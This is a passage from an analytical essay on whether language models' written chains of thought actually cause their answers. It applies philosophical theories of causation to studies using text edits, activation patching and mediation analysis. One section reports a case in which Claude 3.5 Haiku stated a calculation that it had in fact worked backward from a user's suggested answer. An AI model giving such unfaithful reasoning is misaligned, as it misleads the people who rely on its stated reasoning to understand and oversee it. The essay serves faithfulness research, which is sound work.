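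The benchmark seems more useful for comparing versions of one model. Han and colleagues tested two 7-billion-parameter families, MiMo and Olmo 3, before and after reinforcement learning that mainly rewarded correct final answers. Pass rates fell from 60.1% to 46.3% for MiMo and from 61.4% to 50.9% for Olmo. Two families is a small sample, but rewarding only the answer does little to keep a model's reasoning consistent with that answer.

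### Edits that imply one correct answer

A changed answer is better evidence of reliance on the text if the researcher knows in advance what the new answer should be. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) chose tasks in which the model first fills in a structure, such as a checklist, and a fixed rule then determines the answer, so each edit to the structure implies exactly one correct answer.

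In the chemistry task, for example, the model marks statements about a student's work as true or false, and the grade is the number marked true. In one run, Qwen3-8B marked seven statements true and gave a grade of 7. The researchers then changed one of those marks to false without changing the student's work, and when the model completed the grade again, it wrote 6.

Somov and colleagues tested 12 models with between 1.7 billion and 235 billion parameters, with Qwen3's reasoning mode switched off. When a model had filled in the structure correctly, they introduced an error. When it had made a mistake, they corrected it. They then checked how often the answer followed from the structure, before and after the edit. Averaged over the 12 models, the results were:

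| Task | Answer fits the model's own structure | Answer fits the edited structure | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading chemistry answers | 63% | 58% | 46% |
| Checking claims with yes/no questions | 70% | 55% | 46% |
| Checking claims against a table | 29% | 48% | 22% |
| Predicting a program's output from a record of its steps | 46% | 30% | 23% |

Somov and colleagues emphasise that models are consistent with their own structures more often than they are consistent with both their own and the edited structures, by roughly 20 percentage points on three of the tasks. This gap overstates the problem, because the rate for both cannot exceed the rate for either one, and would usually be lower even if models followed edited structures exactly as often as their own. It is fairer to compare the rate for models' own structures with the rate for edited ones. That drop is small for grading and larger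 for fact-checking and code, while on the table task models followed the edited structure more often than their own.

The code results are the most striking. Answers from Qwen3-235B, the largest model, fitted its own record of the program's steps 74% of the time, but fitted the edited record only 17% of the time. For Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, the rate fell only from 60% to 47%. A more capable model can probably work out the output directly from the program, so it needs the record less.

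Somov and colleagues then gave eight models a tool that applied the rule, so each model only had to pass the structure to the tool. In most cases, the gap fell below three percentage points. They conclude that much of the gap arose because the models had difficulty applying the rule, but they also take the code result as evidence that strong models had been bypassing the record. The tool experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because the tool removes both the calculation and the direct route from question to answer.

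They also found that models generally followed planted errors more often than corrections. This comparison is weaker because they made corrections only where the model had already made an error, and those problems were probably harder. Difficulty is the kind of shared cause that Woodward's conditions are meant to exclude.

Further training helped on some tasks. Somov and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to prefer responses that followed the edit, and it then passed both checks on chemistry grading 73% of the time, up from 52%. On fact-checking, its accuracy rose from 63% to 92% and its consistency with its own checklist rose from 72% to 93%, but it passed both checks 29% of the time, down from 31%. The model therefore became more accurate and consistent on fact-checking without relying more on the checklist.

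### Dividing an effect between the question and the chain

Researchers who add a hint to a question often want to know how much of its effect passes through the chain of thought. Mediation analysis is the usual method for dividing an effect this way. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) traces the main idea to Robins and Greenland, who in 1992 proposed a way to measure how much of an effect bypasses a given pathway. For example, part of the effect of quitting smoking on heart attacks does not involve high blood pressure. Pearl later named the part that bypasses the pathway the natural direct effect.

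Suppose q₀ is the plain question and q₁ is the question with a hint, and let c₀ and c₁ be the chains that a model writes in response to each. The researcher pastes each chain after each question and records the probability that the model gives the hinted answer. These invented figures show how the method works:

| | Plain chain (c₀) | Hinted chain (c₁) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question (q₀) | 0.10 | 0.40 |
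| Hinted question (q₁) | 0.35 | 0.80 |

Writing P(q, c) for the probability in each cell:

- Total effect = P(q₁, c₁) − P(q₀, c₀) = 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70
- Natural direct effect = P(q₁, c₀) − P(q₀, c₀) = 0.35 − 0.10 = 0.25
- Natural indirect effect = P(q₀, c₁) − P(q₀, c₀) = 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30

The direct and indirect effects add up to 0.55, which leaves 0.15 of the total unexplained. This remainder is the interaction:

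- P(q₁, c₁) − P(q₁, c₀) − P(q₀, c₁) + P(q₀, c₀) = 0.80 − 0.35 − 0.40 + 0.10 = 0.15

Mediated interaction appears only when the hint is in the question and has also affected the chain. *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* (Ikram and VanderWeele, 2015) illustrates it with acid reflux. Reflux inflames the gullet, and in the paper's simplified account, the inflammation can lead to cancer only if the reflux continues, because otherwise the inflammation heals.

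So the share due to the chain depends on whether it includes the interaction. It is 43% (0.30 / 0.70) without the interaction and 64% (0.45 / 0.70) with it. *Decomposition of Total Effect with the Notion of Natural Counterfactual Interaction Effect* (2020) sets out both ways of dividing the total. Medical researchers often use the larger figure. For example, *Guide to Decomposition of Causal Effects Into Mediation, Interaction, and Direct Effects* counts this kind of interaction in the "percentage mediated". The choice is a convention, and reporting all four probabilities is safer.

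In a linear model there is no interaction, so the direct and indirect effects add up to the total. Language models are far from linear, and the interaction can be the whole effect. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* gives the example of a drug that activates certain proteins and then attacks a disease together with them. Neither the drug nor the activated proteins work alone, so the direct and indirect effects are both zero, although the drug works. An indirect effect of zero therefore does not show that a chain played no part.

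The word "natural" means that the comparison uses the chain that the model would have written anyway. If the researcher chooses the chain, the result is a controlled direct effect, which here is 0.25 with the plain chain and 0.40 with the hinted one. Models usually write different chains on different runs, so the natural effects are averages over them:

- Natural direct effect = Σ_c [P(q₁, c) − P(q₀, c)] × p(c | q₀)
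- Natural indirect effect = Σ_c P(q₀, c) × [p(c | q₁) − p(c | q₀)]

Here p(c | q) is the probability that the model writes chain c in response to question q. The formulas assume that the random draws used to generate the chain are independent of those used to generate the answer, which is true if the researcher uses fresh draws for each.

These quantities are hard to measure in people. Pearl's example is a drug that causes headaches, which lead patients to take aspirin. To find the indirect effect, a doctor would have to withhold the drug and give each patient the aspirin they would have taken with it, and the only way to learn that amount is to give them the drug. With a language model, the researcher can simply write the chain under one question and paste it under the other. The mismatched pairs can be odd, however, since a hinted chain may refer to a hint that the plain question does not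 contain. (A chain can also carry a hint's effect without mentioning the hint, which a later section takes up.)

### Editing the chain for 204 + 443

If a researcher changes only the written sum (C) in the running example, from 647 to 648, the chain fails the check (T = 0) and the model answers with its internal sum (M) instead, which is still 647. Any other wrong sum has the same result, so for this question the chain is not a total cause of the answer.

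Suppose the researcher changes C to 648 and also holds T at 1. The model answers 648, so the chain is a direct cause. This experiment has the same structure as the geneticist's, with the internal sum as the backup.

Holding T fixed is harder in a real model, where a researcher can't simply find the check and set it. One approach is to write an edit that passes the check. Kang and colleagues came close to this when they changed the last two mentions of the total to the same new value, and the model nearly always gave that value as its answer.

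Most published tests measure only the total effect, because they edit the text and let the model respond freely. In *Project Ariadne*, for example, Khanzadeh (2026) reversed the logic of the first step in a GPT-4o agent's reasoning, let the agent rewrite the later steps, and compared the answers. The answer stayed essentially the same in 92% of general knowledge cases and 96% of science cases, but in only 20% of mathematical ones. These percentages are rough because the audit covered just 30 reasoning chains.

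Khanzadeh concludes that the reasoning was not essential on factual questions, but also reports that the agent often noticed the contradiction and went back to its original view. If so, the later steps may have helped restore the answer. The total effect can be zero whether the model ignores the chain or reads, checks and repairs it.

The definition of a direct cause also has a limitation. If the researcher holds T at 0 and changes M, the answer changes, so the internal sum is a direct cause too. Both findings correctly describe how the variables are connected, but they do not establish which source supplied the 647 in this run, which is a question about actual causation.

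### Whether any influence is enough

Critics can object that the condition "some intervention on X would change Y" is far too easy to satisfy. Almost every token in a chain of thought, even a comma, would count as a cause of the answer, as it would under Lewis's influence theory.

Woodward accepts that weak causes are still causes, but holds that some causal relationships are more useful than others for explanation and control. One reason is that some are more stable, meaning that they continue to hold under more changes in background conditions. Woodward's *Sensitive and Insensitive Causation* connects stability to how people judge causal claims in ordinary life and in science. The effect of a comma might disappear if the question were slightly reworded, while the effect of a wrong total might survive many such changes.

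Another reason is specificity, meaning how finely changes in the cause control changes in the effect. A radio's tuning dial has high specificity because each position brings in a different station, while the on/off switch only determines whether there is any sound. Calcott (2017), in *Causal specificity and the instructive–permissive distinction*, applies the idea to biology, where the presence of one protein can trigger the growth of an entire body part. The protein permits the growth but does not direct its details. Some text in a chain may work like that protein. A phrase such as "let me check" may start a useful calculation without determining its result, while a written total can determine which number the model gives. (Woodward's third criterion, proportionality, concerns whether a cause is described at the right level of detail, and comes up in a later section.)

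Researchers can measure both specificity and stability. The chemistry task tests specificity well because different checklists imply different grades, so a model that merely reacts to being edited will often give the wrong one. A yes/no verdict is a poorer test because any disturbance that changes the answer will produce the expected one. On stability, Qwen3-235B followed the edited structure 83% of the time when grading chemistry but only 12% of the time when checking claims with yes/no questions. The model does rely on what it has written in some tasks, but a result from one task is a poor basis for predicting another.

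This reply doesn't provide a threshold below which an influence stops mattering. That is a reasonable limitation for general claims about a model, because the size, stability and specificity of an effect are more informative than a yes or no. It is less satisfactory for someone who wants to know whether one sentence was responsible for one decision, since a sentence whose influence is generally weak and unstable may still have been decisive in that case.

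## The mechanistic view

An interventionist can show that a sentence can change an answer without finding out whether it did so on a particular occasion. Mechanists study the particular occasion, and hold that one event causes another if a continuous process, or an organised set of working parts, led from the first to the second. Someone who filmed Suzy and Billy throwing rocks at the bottle could follow each rock and see which one hit it, without asking what would have happened if either child had not thrown.

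### Continuous processes

Salmon (1994), in *Causality without Counterfactuals*, starts by distinguishing causal processes from things that only look like them. Suppose a spotlight rotates in the centre of a round building. A red filter placed in the beam turns the light red from there to the wall. A red filter held against the wall turns the spot red only at that place, and the spot is white again once it moves on. The beam carries the change, which Salmon called a "mark", and the moving spot does not, so only the beam is a causal process.

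The philosopher Nancy Cartwright found a flaw in this test. If someone fits a red lens to the lamp just before the spot reaches the filter on the wall, the spot turns red there and stays red, so it seems to carry the mark. To rule this out, Salmon had to add the requirement that the spot would have stayed white without the filter, which is a counterfactual. Philip Kitcher then argued that Salmon's theory was really a counterfactual theory with some additions.

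In reply, Salmon borrows from Phil Dowe and removes marks from the definition. A causal process now carries a conserved quantity, such as momentum or electric charge, and two processes interact causally when they meet and exchange such a quantity. If a baseball and a nitrogen molecule hit a window together and it breaks, the baseball broke it, because the baseball's momentum, unlike the molecule's, accounts for the momentum of the flying glass.

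One drawback of this theory is that omissions can't be causes, since no process leads from something that never happened. Dowe accepts this in *Causes are Physically Connected to their Effects*, and elsewhere calls such cases "quasi-causation". Unlike an interventionist, Dowe can't say that a check the model skipped caused its wrong answer.

Conserved quantities are also of little use for studying chains of thought. Energy and charge move through the computer's chips whatever the model writes, so they don't help distinguish reasoning that produced the answer from reasoning that didn't.

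### Organised parts

A second version of the view suits language models better. Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking about Mechanisms*, define mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. For example, when one nerve cell signals to another, it releases molecules that drift across a gap, bind to receptors and change the second cell's voltage. If a biologist draws the mechanism as A → B → C, each arrow stands for an activity, and the description is incomplete until someone can explain every arrow.

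Stuart Glennan proposed in 1996 that causal claims outside fundamental physics are true because of mechanisms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) reports the objection that this is circular, because the parts of a mechanism must interact causally. Glennan answered that each interaction can be explained by a lower-level mechanism, until the explanation reaches basic physical laws, which he did not regard as causal.

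In a language model, the entities are activations (the intermediate numbers the network computes) and the activities are operations that copy, compare and combine them. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers who study the insides of networks are looking for mechanisms in this sense.

A written argument is not itself a mechanism, because its premises support its conclusion by logic whether or not any computation followed it.

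The mechanistic view is attractive because it describes what happened, so a backup that was never used does not affect the analysis. This makes it suitable for questions about a single decision. A researcher with the weights can record every activation in the original run, but working out what those activations were doing is difficult.

### Activation patching

The usual tool is activation patching. At each token, a model keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer of the network reads the list and adds to it. To find out whether the activations at one place carry a certain piece of information to the answer, a researcher can:

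1. run the model on the original question and record its answer;
2. run it on a second question that differs in one fact, and save the activations at the chosen token and layer;
3. run the original question again and, at that token and layer, overwrite the activations with the saved ones;
4. let the model finish, and see what it answers.

If the patch changes the answer to the one the second fact implies, the patched location very probably carried that fact. Any other change shows only that the location matters in some way, because the patch may just have disrupted the computation.

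### Causal abstraction

A single patch tests one place in a network. Causal abstraction, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2021, extends the method to test the claim that a network carries out a simpler procedure that someone has written down.

The researcher first matches each variable in the procedure to a place in the network. Let H be the procedure, N the network, and V a variable matched to place p. Take two questions, b and s. The researcher runs both H and N on b, but gives V, and the activations at p, the values they would have had on s. The match is then:

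- the share of pairs (b, s) for which N(b, p ← p(s)) = H(b, V ← V(s))

If the share is 1 for every variable, the procedure is an accurate summary of the network on those questions.

A chain of thought can serve as the procedure. For 204 + 443, the chain adds 400, then 40, then 3, giving partial sums of 604, 644 and 647. For 304 + 443, the first partial sum would be 704. If the network works as the chain describes, replacing the activations for 604 with those for 704 should change the answer from 647 to 747. A network that added the ones, tens and hundreds separately would give the same total as the chain on every question, but it need not represent 604 anywhere.

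Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, make the same distinction. They call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its steps also match the model's internal steps. The most demanding claim about stated reasoning requires explanatory faithfulness.

### Patching the stated steps

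Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, patched reasoning that models had written themselves. Each prompt listed facts about made-up names, in the form "The r of X is Y". The model had to follow a chain of two to six of these facts, stating the name it reached at each step, and then give the answer. There were 50 problems for each chain length.

For each step, they wrote a second version of the prompt in which one changed fact led to a different name. They made sure the original list contained the facts needed to continue from that new name, so each patch had one predicted answer. They saved the activations where the model stated the new name, patched them in where it had stated the original name, and let it write the rest of the chain from there. They kept only the problems where the model had originally followed the format and answered correctly,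 which left 224 of 250 for Alibaba's Qwen3-4B.

With patches at layer 8 of 36, Qwen3-4B gave the predicted answer 76.9% of the time, over 851 patches. They compared this with several controls:

| Control | Result |
|---|---|
| Same activations patched in at a random place | 11.3% gave the predicted answer |
| Patch to the fact in the prompt, with the whole chain rewritten | 83% gave the predicted answer |
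| Patch after the answer | No answers changed |
| Patch with a name from an unrelated problem | 1% to 15% gave that name |

The 83% is a rough ceiling, because even changing the underlying fact did not always work. The stated steps reached about 93% of that ceiling (the paper's figure of 96% does not follow from its own numbers). Patches stopped having an effect by layer 20, presumably because information about the name had already passed to later tokens in earlier layers.

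Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane also ran a text-editing test on the same steps. They replaced the name in the chain, cut off everything after it and let the model continue. The model then gave the predicted answer 88.2% of the time. Among matched cases, the answer changed only under text editing in 111 and only under patching in 14. The gap between the two methods was 20.2 percentage points on two-step problems and 6.6 on six-step ones. They conclude that text editing overstates how much the reasoning caused the answer, and that developers should treat its scores as upper bounds.

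That conclusion is too strong. Both tests are interventions, but they make the change in different places. Editing the text replaces the name at every layer. A patch at layer 8 leaves the original name in the text and in the layers below, where later tokens can still attend to it. Some of the gap may therefore come from an incomplete replacement. The model also generates the later steps anew in both tests, so either change may affect the answer partly through that new text.

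The smaller Qwen3-1.7B did worse, with an overall rate of 54.8% at its best middle layer. Its rate fell from 68.4% on two-step problems to 29.7% on six-step ones, while Qwen3-4B stayed between 75% and 79%. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane take this as a sign that the weaker model's steps become decorative as problems get harder. But a patched model reaches the predicted answer only if it completes the remaining steps correctly, and only 120 of the smaller model's 250 runs were usable to begin with. Its text-editing rate also fell as problems got longer, which suggests that ordinary mistakes explain part of the drop.

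The study covers only two models from one family and one kind of artificial problem, with outputs generated by always taking the most likely next token. Still, its main result is good evidence that a stated step can supply the content that later reasoning uses.

### A score of zero for the same model

Another patching study gave Qwen3-4B a score of exactly zero. Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, compared a prompt that included reasoning with one that did not. They replaced the activations at the reasoning tokens with activations from the prompt without reasoning, and measured how far the log-probability of the reference answer fell. They then did the same at randomly chosen tokens outside the reasoning. If D₁ is the fall for the reasoning tokens and D₂ the average fall for the others, the mediation index at each layer is:

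- (D₁ − D₂) / (D₁ + D₂), or 0 if this is negative or both falls are tiny

On 20 yes/no questions that call for several facts, Phi-mini-MoE, a small Microsoft model, had the highest average index across layers, at 0.123. Phi-4-mini-reasoning, which Microsoft trained to reason, scored 0.082, while the much larger Phi-4 scored 0.0065. On school word problems, an old dialogue model scored from 0 to 0.868, depending on the problem.

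Low scores are hard to interpret. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues acknowledge that a model may read the reasoning in its early layers and move the information to other tokens, after which patching the reasoning tokens has no effect. The index is then zero at later layers even though the answer depended on the reasoning.

A bigger problem is that the models did not write the reasoning in these prompts. It came from the datasets, and a test on common misconceptions included no reasoning, only the cue "Let's think step by step". The near-zero scores in that test show that a short cue had little effect, but they are not evidence about whether models use their own reasoning. For Qwen3-4B, the 76.9% is better evidence on that question, at least for problems that the model has to work through in order.

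### Where the answer forms

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, investigated when a model first has its answer. They used short systems of equations such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?" and trained probes to read the values of A and B from the activations at every token and layer. In all nine models they tested on this format, the probes identified A at most 26% of the time before the chain of thought began, and at least 93% of the time once it was under way. They identified B, which takes only one sum, 29% to 67% of the time before the chain began. When a problem included an equation that the answer did not need, the one model tested on such problems mostly left that equation unsolved.

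They then patched activations in Qwen2.5-7B, one equation and four layers at a time. Patching the chain often changed the answer to that of the other problem, but patching the question rarely did. Each result depended mainly on the most recent equation that stated the information needed to compute it.

Unlike Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, Kudo and colleagues kept the rest of the chain's text fixed and let the model write only the token under test. Their patches therefore show that the answer depends on activations in the chain even when the model can't rewrite the later steps. The chain may still have been unnecessary, because without it the model might have relied more on the question.

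These findings fit the earlier probe results better than they first seem to, because those probes did worst on logical deduction, the task closest to this arithmetic. The study also gave the models three worked examples that set out the exact steps to write, so the result may not extend to reasoning without prescribed steps.

Patching can also go in the opposite direction, from a run with reasoning to one without. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, did this on school mathematics with small groups of internal features. The patch made the answer more likely in a model with 2.8 billion parameters but had no reliable effect in one with 70 million. So what the larger model computed while reasoning was useful even without the written reasoning.

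### Working backwards from a given answer

A step in a model's stated reasoning can help produce an answer and still misrepresent where the answer came from. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a clear case in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The study used attribution graphs, which break a model's activations into interpretable features and trace which features affected which others on a single prompt.

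In one problem, the model had to find the square root of 0.64 and multiply it by 5. The graph showed it calculating the root, 0.8, and then the product, 4. In another, it had to multiply the cosine of a large number by 5, and the user mentioned having got 4. The model can't calculate such a cosine on its own. It wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and the answer was 4, but the graph showed that it got 0.8 by dividing the user's 4 by 5.

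If a researcher changed 0.8 to 0.6 in either chain, the model would probably give a different answer, so a text-editing test could well fail to distinguish the two. The graphs distinguish the chains because they also trace what produced the step. But the method has serious limits. It studies a simplified copy of the model that does not reproduce everything the model does, and Lindsey and colleagues reported that it gave them satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

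### Whether mechanisms are anything more than interventions

Almost all of this evidence comes from interventions. Patching sets activations from outside, and Lindsey and colleagues tested their graphs by suppressing features, so an interventionist can reasonably ask what the mechanistic view adds.

Salmon's later treatment of marks supplies a reply. A doctor may follow a substance through the body with a radioactive tracer, but nobody thinks the tracer makes the process causal. Patching can likewise be a way to find a mechanism without being part of the definition of a mechanism. Machamer and colleagues also describe how experimenters change one part of a mechanism and use the result as evidence for their account of it.

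This reply defends the definition, but it gives the mechanist no evidence that an interventionist could not use. In practice, an interventionist can say that the chain affects the answer after changing the chain and seeing the answer change, while a mechanist has to explain the stages in between and show that they were active in the run in question. The cosine case suggests that the extra work can be worthwhile.

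### Which process counts

A standard attention layer gives every earlier token at least a little weight, so some process always runs from a model's chain of thought to its answer. If any such connection were enough for causation, every chain of thought would count as a cause of the answer that follows it.

Process theorists faced the problem that a causal process alone does not reveal which of its features mattered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Processes* gives Woodward's example of a player who chalks a mark on the white ball and then uses that ball to sink the black. An unbroken process leads from the chalking to the pocket, but the chalk mark did not cause the black ball to go in.

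The mechanist therefore has to say what the mechanism is meant to explain, and at what level. Biologists who study nerve cells usually stop at molecules and ions because quantum physics would not help them. Williams and colleagues argue that the right level for explaining a neural network also depends on the purpose. To explain why a model answered 647 rather than another number, the account must follow whatever carried that value. A list of matrix multiplications is too detailed for this, and "the model attended to its reasoning" is too vague.

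Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, proposes a standard of evidence for claims at this level. Finding information in a network, finding parts that matter and showing that a patch has an effect all fall short of showing that the model used the information. The researcher should repeat each test with a control that is as similar as possible but lacks the particular information, and count only the excess:

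- specific effect = effect of the real intervention − effect of the control

Eftekharizadeh studied explanations that models gave after answering, but the lesson also applies to chains of thought. A sentence attributing a wrong answer to an expert made models 64 to 68 percentage points more likely to choose that answer, and their explanations rarely mentioned the expert. Patching activations from the answer into the explanation had an effect of 0.194 on the measure used, compared with 0.189 when the activations came from a run in which the expert had named a different option. Almost all of the effect was therefore unrelated to what the expert had said.

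In another test, Eftekharizadeh found a direction in a model's activations that encoded the expert's choice very accurately. Changing the activations along it had a larger effect than changing them along a random direction. But a direction fitted to scrambled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of that effect, so the random control alone would have made the test look successful.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane come fairly close to this standard, because a patch that merely disturbed the model would rarely produce the one answer that the new name implied. The mediation index meets it less well because it counts any fall in the answer's probability, whatever the cause. Under Eftekharizadeh's rules, a failed test means only "not established", because the model may use the information through an untested route. Qwen3-4B's zero is also most fairly read as "not established".

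### The route to 647

The equations for 204 + 443 specify what the answer depends on, but a mechanist also needs to know what carries each value. In the version with two routes, R carries the written sum to the answer and N carries the internal one. If the check shuts off N first, the internal sum never reaches the answer, so the chain produced the 647. If both values arrive and the model gives priority to the chain, the final operation still copies R. The chain caused the answer in both cases, including in the version where Lewis's series of dependences failed.

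Interventionists count the internal sum as a direct cause too. Mechanists deny that it caused this answer, because the check passed and the model did not use the sum's value.

Patching could test this verdict. If a researcher replaces the value in R with 648 after the check has passed, the model should answer 648. Replacing the internal sum with 648 should leave the answer at 647. Because the check has already passed, the researcher does not need to hold it fixed, which was the difficulty with editing the text.

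The verdict would change if the model were wired differently. If the last stage adds up support from both sources, as the mixed probabilities in Kang and colleagues' runs suggest, both helped to produce the answer. If the model had copied its internal sum into the chain instead of working out the total there, the process would begin with the internal sum. The written total would then be a stage on the way to the answer, but the steps that add 400, 40 and 3 would have contributed nothing to the answer. Patching the first partial sum from 604 to 704 could reveal the copying, because the written total would stay at 647 instead of changing to 747.

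## The actual-causation view

Neither the chain nor the internal sum caused the answer to 204 + 443 under the but-for test, but both are direct causes under the interventionist definition. Someone who asks what caused the answer in this run wants to know which of the two it was. Mechanists find out by tracing the route inside the network, while theorists of actual causation look for a general rule that anyone could apply to the equations and the values from the run.

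### Preemption, overdetermination and switches

Theorists test their rules on a small set of cases. Suzy and Billy's rocks are the standard case of preemption. In the overdetermination case, two fires reach a building at the same time, and either alone would have burned it down. In the switch case, a lever sends current through one of two circuits, and the lamp lights either way.

Most people judge that Suzy's throw caused the bottle to break, that each fire caused the building to burn down, and that the lever's position did not cause the lamp to light. Under the but-for test, none of these is a cause, so the test is right only about the lever.

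Chains of thought can have any of these structures. A model may take its answer from the chain while an internal answer is available as a backup, as Billy's rock was. The chain and the internal answer may also both contribute to the same answer, each strongly enough to produce it alone. Or a sentence in the chain may select a method, much as the lever selects a circuit. For example, a model may write that it will add column by column, though starting from the hundreds would have given the same total.

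### The modified Halpern–Pearl definition

The best-known rule comes from the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, who published versions in 2001 and 2005. Halpern simplified it in 2015, and Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, set out this "modified" version. Let X be the suspected cause, with actual value x, and let Y be the outcome, with actual value y. Then X = x is an actual cause of Y = y if:

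- AC1: X = x and Y = y both happened.
- AC2: For some alternative value x′ and some set of other variables W, whose actual values were w, Y ≠ y under do(X = x′, W = w).
- AC3: X is minimal. If X is a group of variables, no smaller group taken from it satisfies AC2.

The variables in W are the witness. If W is empty, AC2 is the but-for test. Otherwise, AC2 requires the outcome to depend on X when the variables in W are held at their actual values. The definition assumes that the equations determine every value. This holds for a language model if the researcher replays the run with the same random draws.

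For the rocks, let ST and BT be 1 if Suzy and Billy throw, SH and BH be 1 if their rocks hit the intact bottle, and BS be 1 if it shatters:

- SH := ST
- BH := 1 if BT = 1 and SH = 0, and otherwise 0
- BS := 1 if SH = 1 or BH = 1, and otherwise 0

Billy's rock never hit the bottle, so BH was 0. If we hold BH at 0 and set ST to 0, nothing hits the bottle and it stays whole, so Suzy's throw is an actual cause. The same argument doesn't work for Billy's throw, because it would require holding SH at 0, and SH was 1.

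*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) gives an example closer to automated decisions. A bank checks the credit of male applicants and rejects everyone else outright. Alice, who has bad credit, applies for a loan and is rejected. A man with her credit would have failed the check, and a woman with good credit would also have been rejected, so neither her sex nor her credit passes the but-for test. But Alice never failed a credit check. If we hold that fact fixed and change her sex, she gets the loan, so her sex was an actual cause. No choice of witness makes her credit an actual cause.

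Halpern and Pass concede that holding facts fixed looks ad hoc at first, but they defend it as a way to isolate one path. If a person's sex affects a loan decision through both salary and perceived reliability, holding reliability fixed isolates the effect through salary. This is a good reason to allow witnesses, but it doesn't establish that every fact about a case is a suitable witness, which is why the switch will be a problem.

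### The verdict on 204 + 443

In the running example, the written sum (C), the internal sum (M) and the answer (A) were all 647, and the chain passed its check (T = 1). We can test whether the chain caused the answer by changing C while holding T at its actual value as the witness. Under do(C = 648, T = 1), the answer is 648, so C = 647 is an actual cause of A = 647.

To test the internal sum, set M to 648. The answer could follow M only if T were 0, but T was 1, and the check does not depend on M. The answer stays at 647 whichever facts the researcher holds fixed, so M = 647 is not an actual cause. An interventionist may hold T at 0, which is why M counted as a direct cause earlier. Restricting witnesses to their actual values turns a claim about how the variables are connected into a claim about this run. (A later section describes an experiment that holds part of the process fixed in a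 real model, by freezing its attention.)

The conclusion about M needs qualifying, because a group of variables can also be a cause. The answer is 648 under do(M = 648, T = 0), and neither change alone produces that answer, whatever the witness. So M = 647 and T = 1 together are an actual cause. Halpern calls each member of such a group "part of a cause", and M, the idle internal sum, counts as a cause by that looser standard.

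This result disappears if we add variables for the two routes from the counterfactual section, R for the written sum and N for the internal one. If we hold N empty, as it was, and set T to 0, neither route has a value, so the model can't answer 647. This makes T = 1 an actual cause by itself, so the pair is no longer minimal and the internal sum is no longer part of the cause. But the check now counts as a cause of the 647, although it is a switch, like the lever, and only selected between two routes that both led there.

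### If the check uses the internal sum

So far the model has checked its chain against the question. Suppose that it compares the chain with its internal sum instead:

- T := 1 if C = M, and otherwise 0

Setting the internal sum M to 648 now makes the chain fail the check, and the model answers 648. M = 647 therefore passes the but-for test and is an actual cause, which it was not before, even though every value in the run is the same. C = 647 is still an actual cause, but only with T held at 1.

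A researcher who edits only the chain can't tell which version is right, because a wrong total fails the check in both versions and the answer stays at 647. Patching the internal sum could distinguish them, because the answer would stay at 647 with the first check and change to 648 with the second. The verdict depends on the causal model, but in this case which causal model is right is a factual question about the network.

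### When either source is enough

Now suppose there is no check, and the language model answers 647 if either C or M is 647. Changing only one of them makes no difference to the answer. Under the modified definition, the only actual cause is the pair. Andreas and Günther (2022), in *Actual Causation*, consider this only partly correct, because they think each source should count as a cause in its own right.

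The 2005 definition gives that result. It allows witnesses to take values they did not have in the actual run, provided that restoring the suspected cause would also restore the outcome. If M is set to 648, the answer depends on C, and restoring C to 647 makes the answer 647 again. So C is a cause, and by the same reasoning so is M.

A defender of the modified definition can reply that each source is at least part of a cause. This reply is weak because the idle internal sum in the four-variable example was also part of a cause, so being part of a cause does not distinguish a source that helped produce the answer from one that did nothing.

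A measure of degree is more informative. Urbaniak and colleagues describe one that Chockler and Halpern proposed in 2004, which gives a cause a responsibility of 1/(k + 1), where k is the number of other variables that would have to change before the outcome depended on the cause. When either source alone would have been enough, k is 1 and each has a responsibility of 1/2. A cause that passes the but-for test has a responsibility of 1.

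### Dependence and production

The modified definition gives the wrong verdict on the lamp. Let S be the position of the lever, let P₁ and P₂ be the two circuits, and let Y be 1 if the lamp is on:

- P₁ := S
- P₂ := 1 − S
- Y := 1 if P₁ = 1 or P₂ = 1, and otherwise 0

In the actual case, S = 1, so P₁ = 1 and P₂ = 0. If we hold P₂ at 0 and set S to 0, both circuits are dead and the lamp is off, so the lever counts as a cause. The same reasoning gave the right verdict on Suzy's throw.

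Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Productive Actual Causation*, trace the difficulty to two ideas of causation. One is dependence, which the but-for test looks for. The other is production, where the cause passes its influence to the outcome through the steps in between, as process theorists such as Salmon held. They require both. For X = x to cause Y = y, some alternative value x′ and some witness W, set to values w′, must satisfy three conditions:

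- Dependence: Y ≠ y under do(X = x′, W = w′), and changing only some of these variables could not alter the outcome.
- Production: a path of arrows leads from X to Y, and every variable along the way changes its value and is itself a cause of Y = y.
- Asymmetry: if X had been x′, then X = x′ would not have met the first two conditions for the same outcome.

A witness can be set to any value, but a variable can be a witness only if it would keep its actual value when X changes to x′. In the lamp example, moving the lever changes both circuits, so neither can be a witness. Without a witness, the lamp stays on when the lever moves, so the lever's position does not count as a cause of the lamp being on. In the example of the two fires, changing one fire does not affect the other. The second fire can therefore be a witness, and when it is set to not burning, whether the building burns depends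 on the first.

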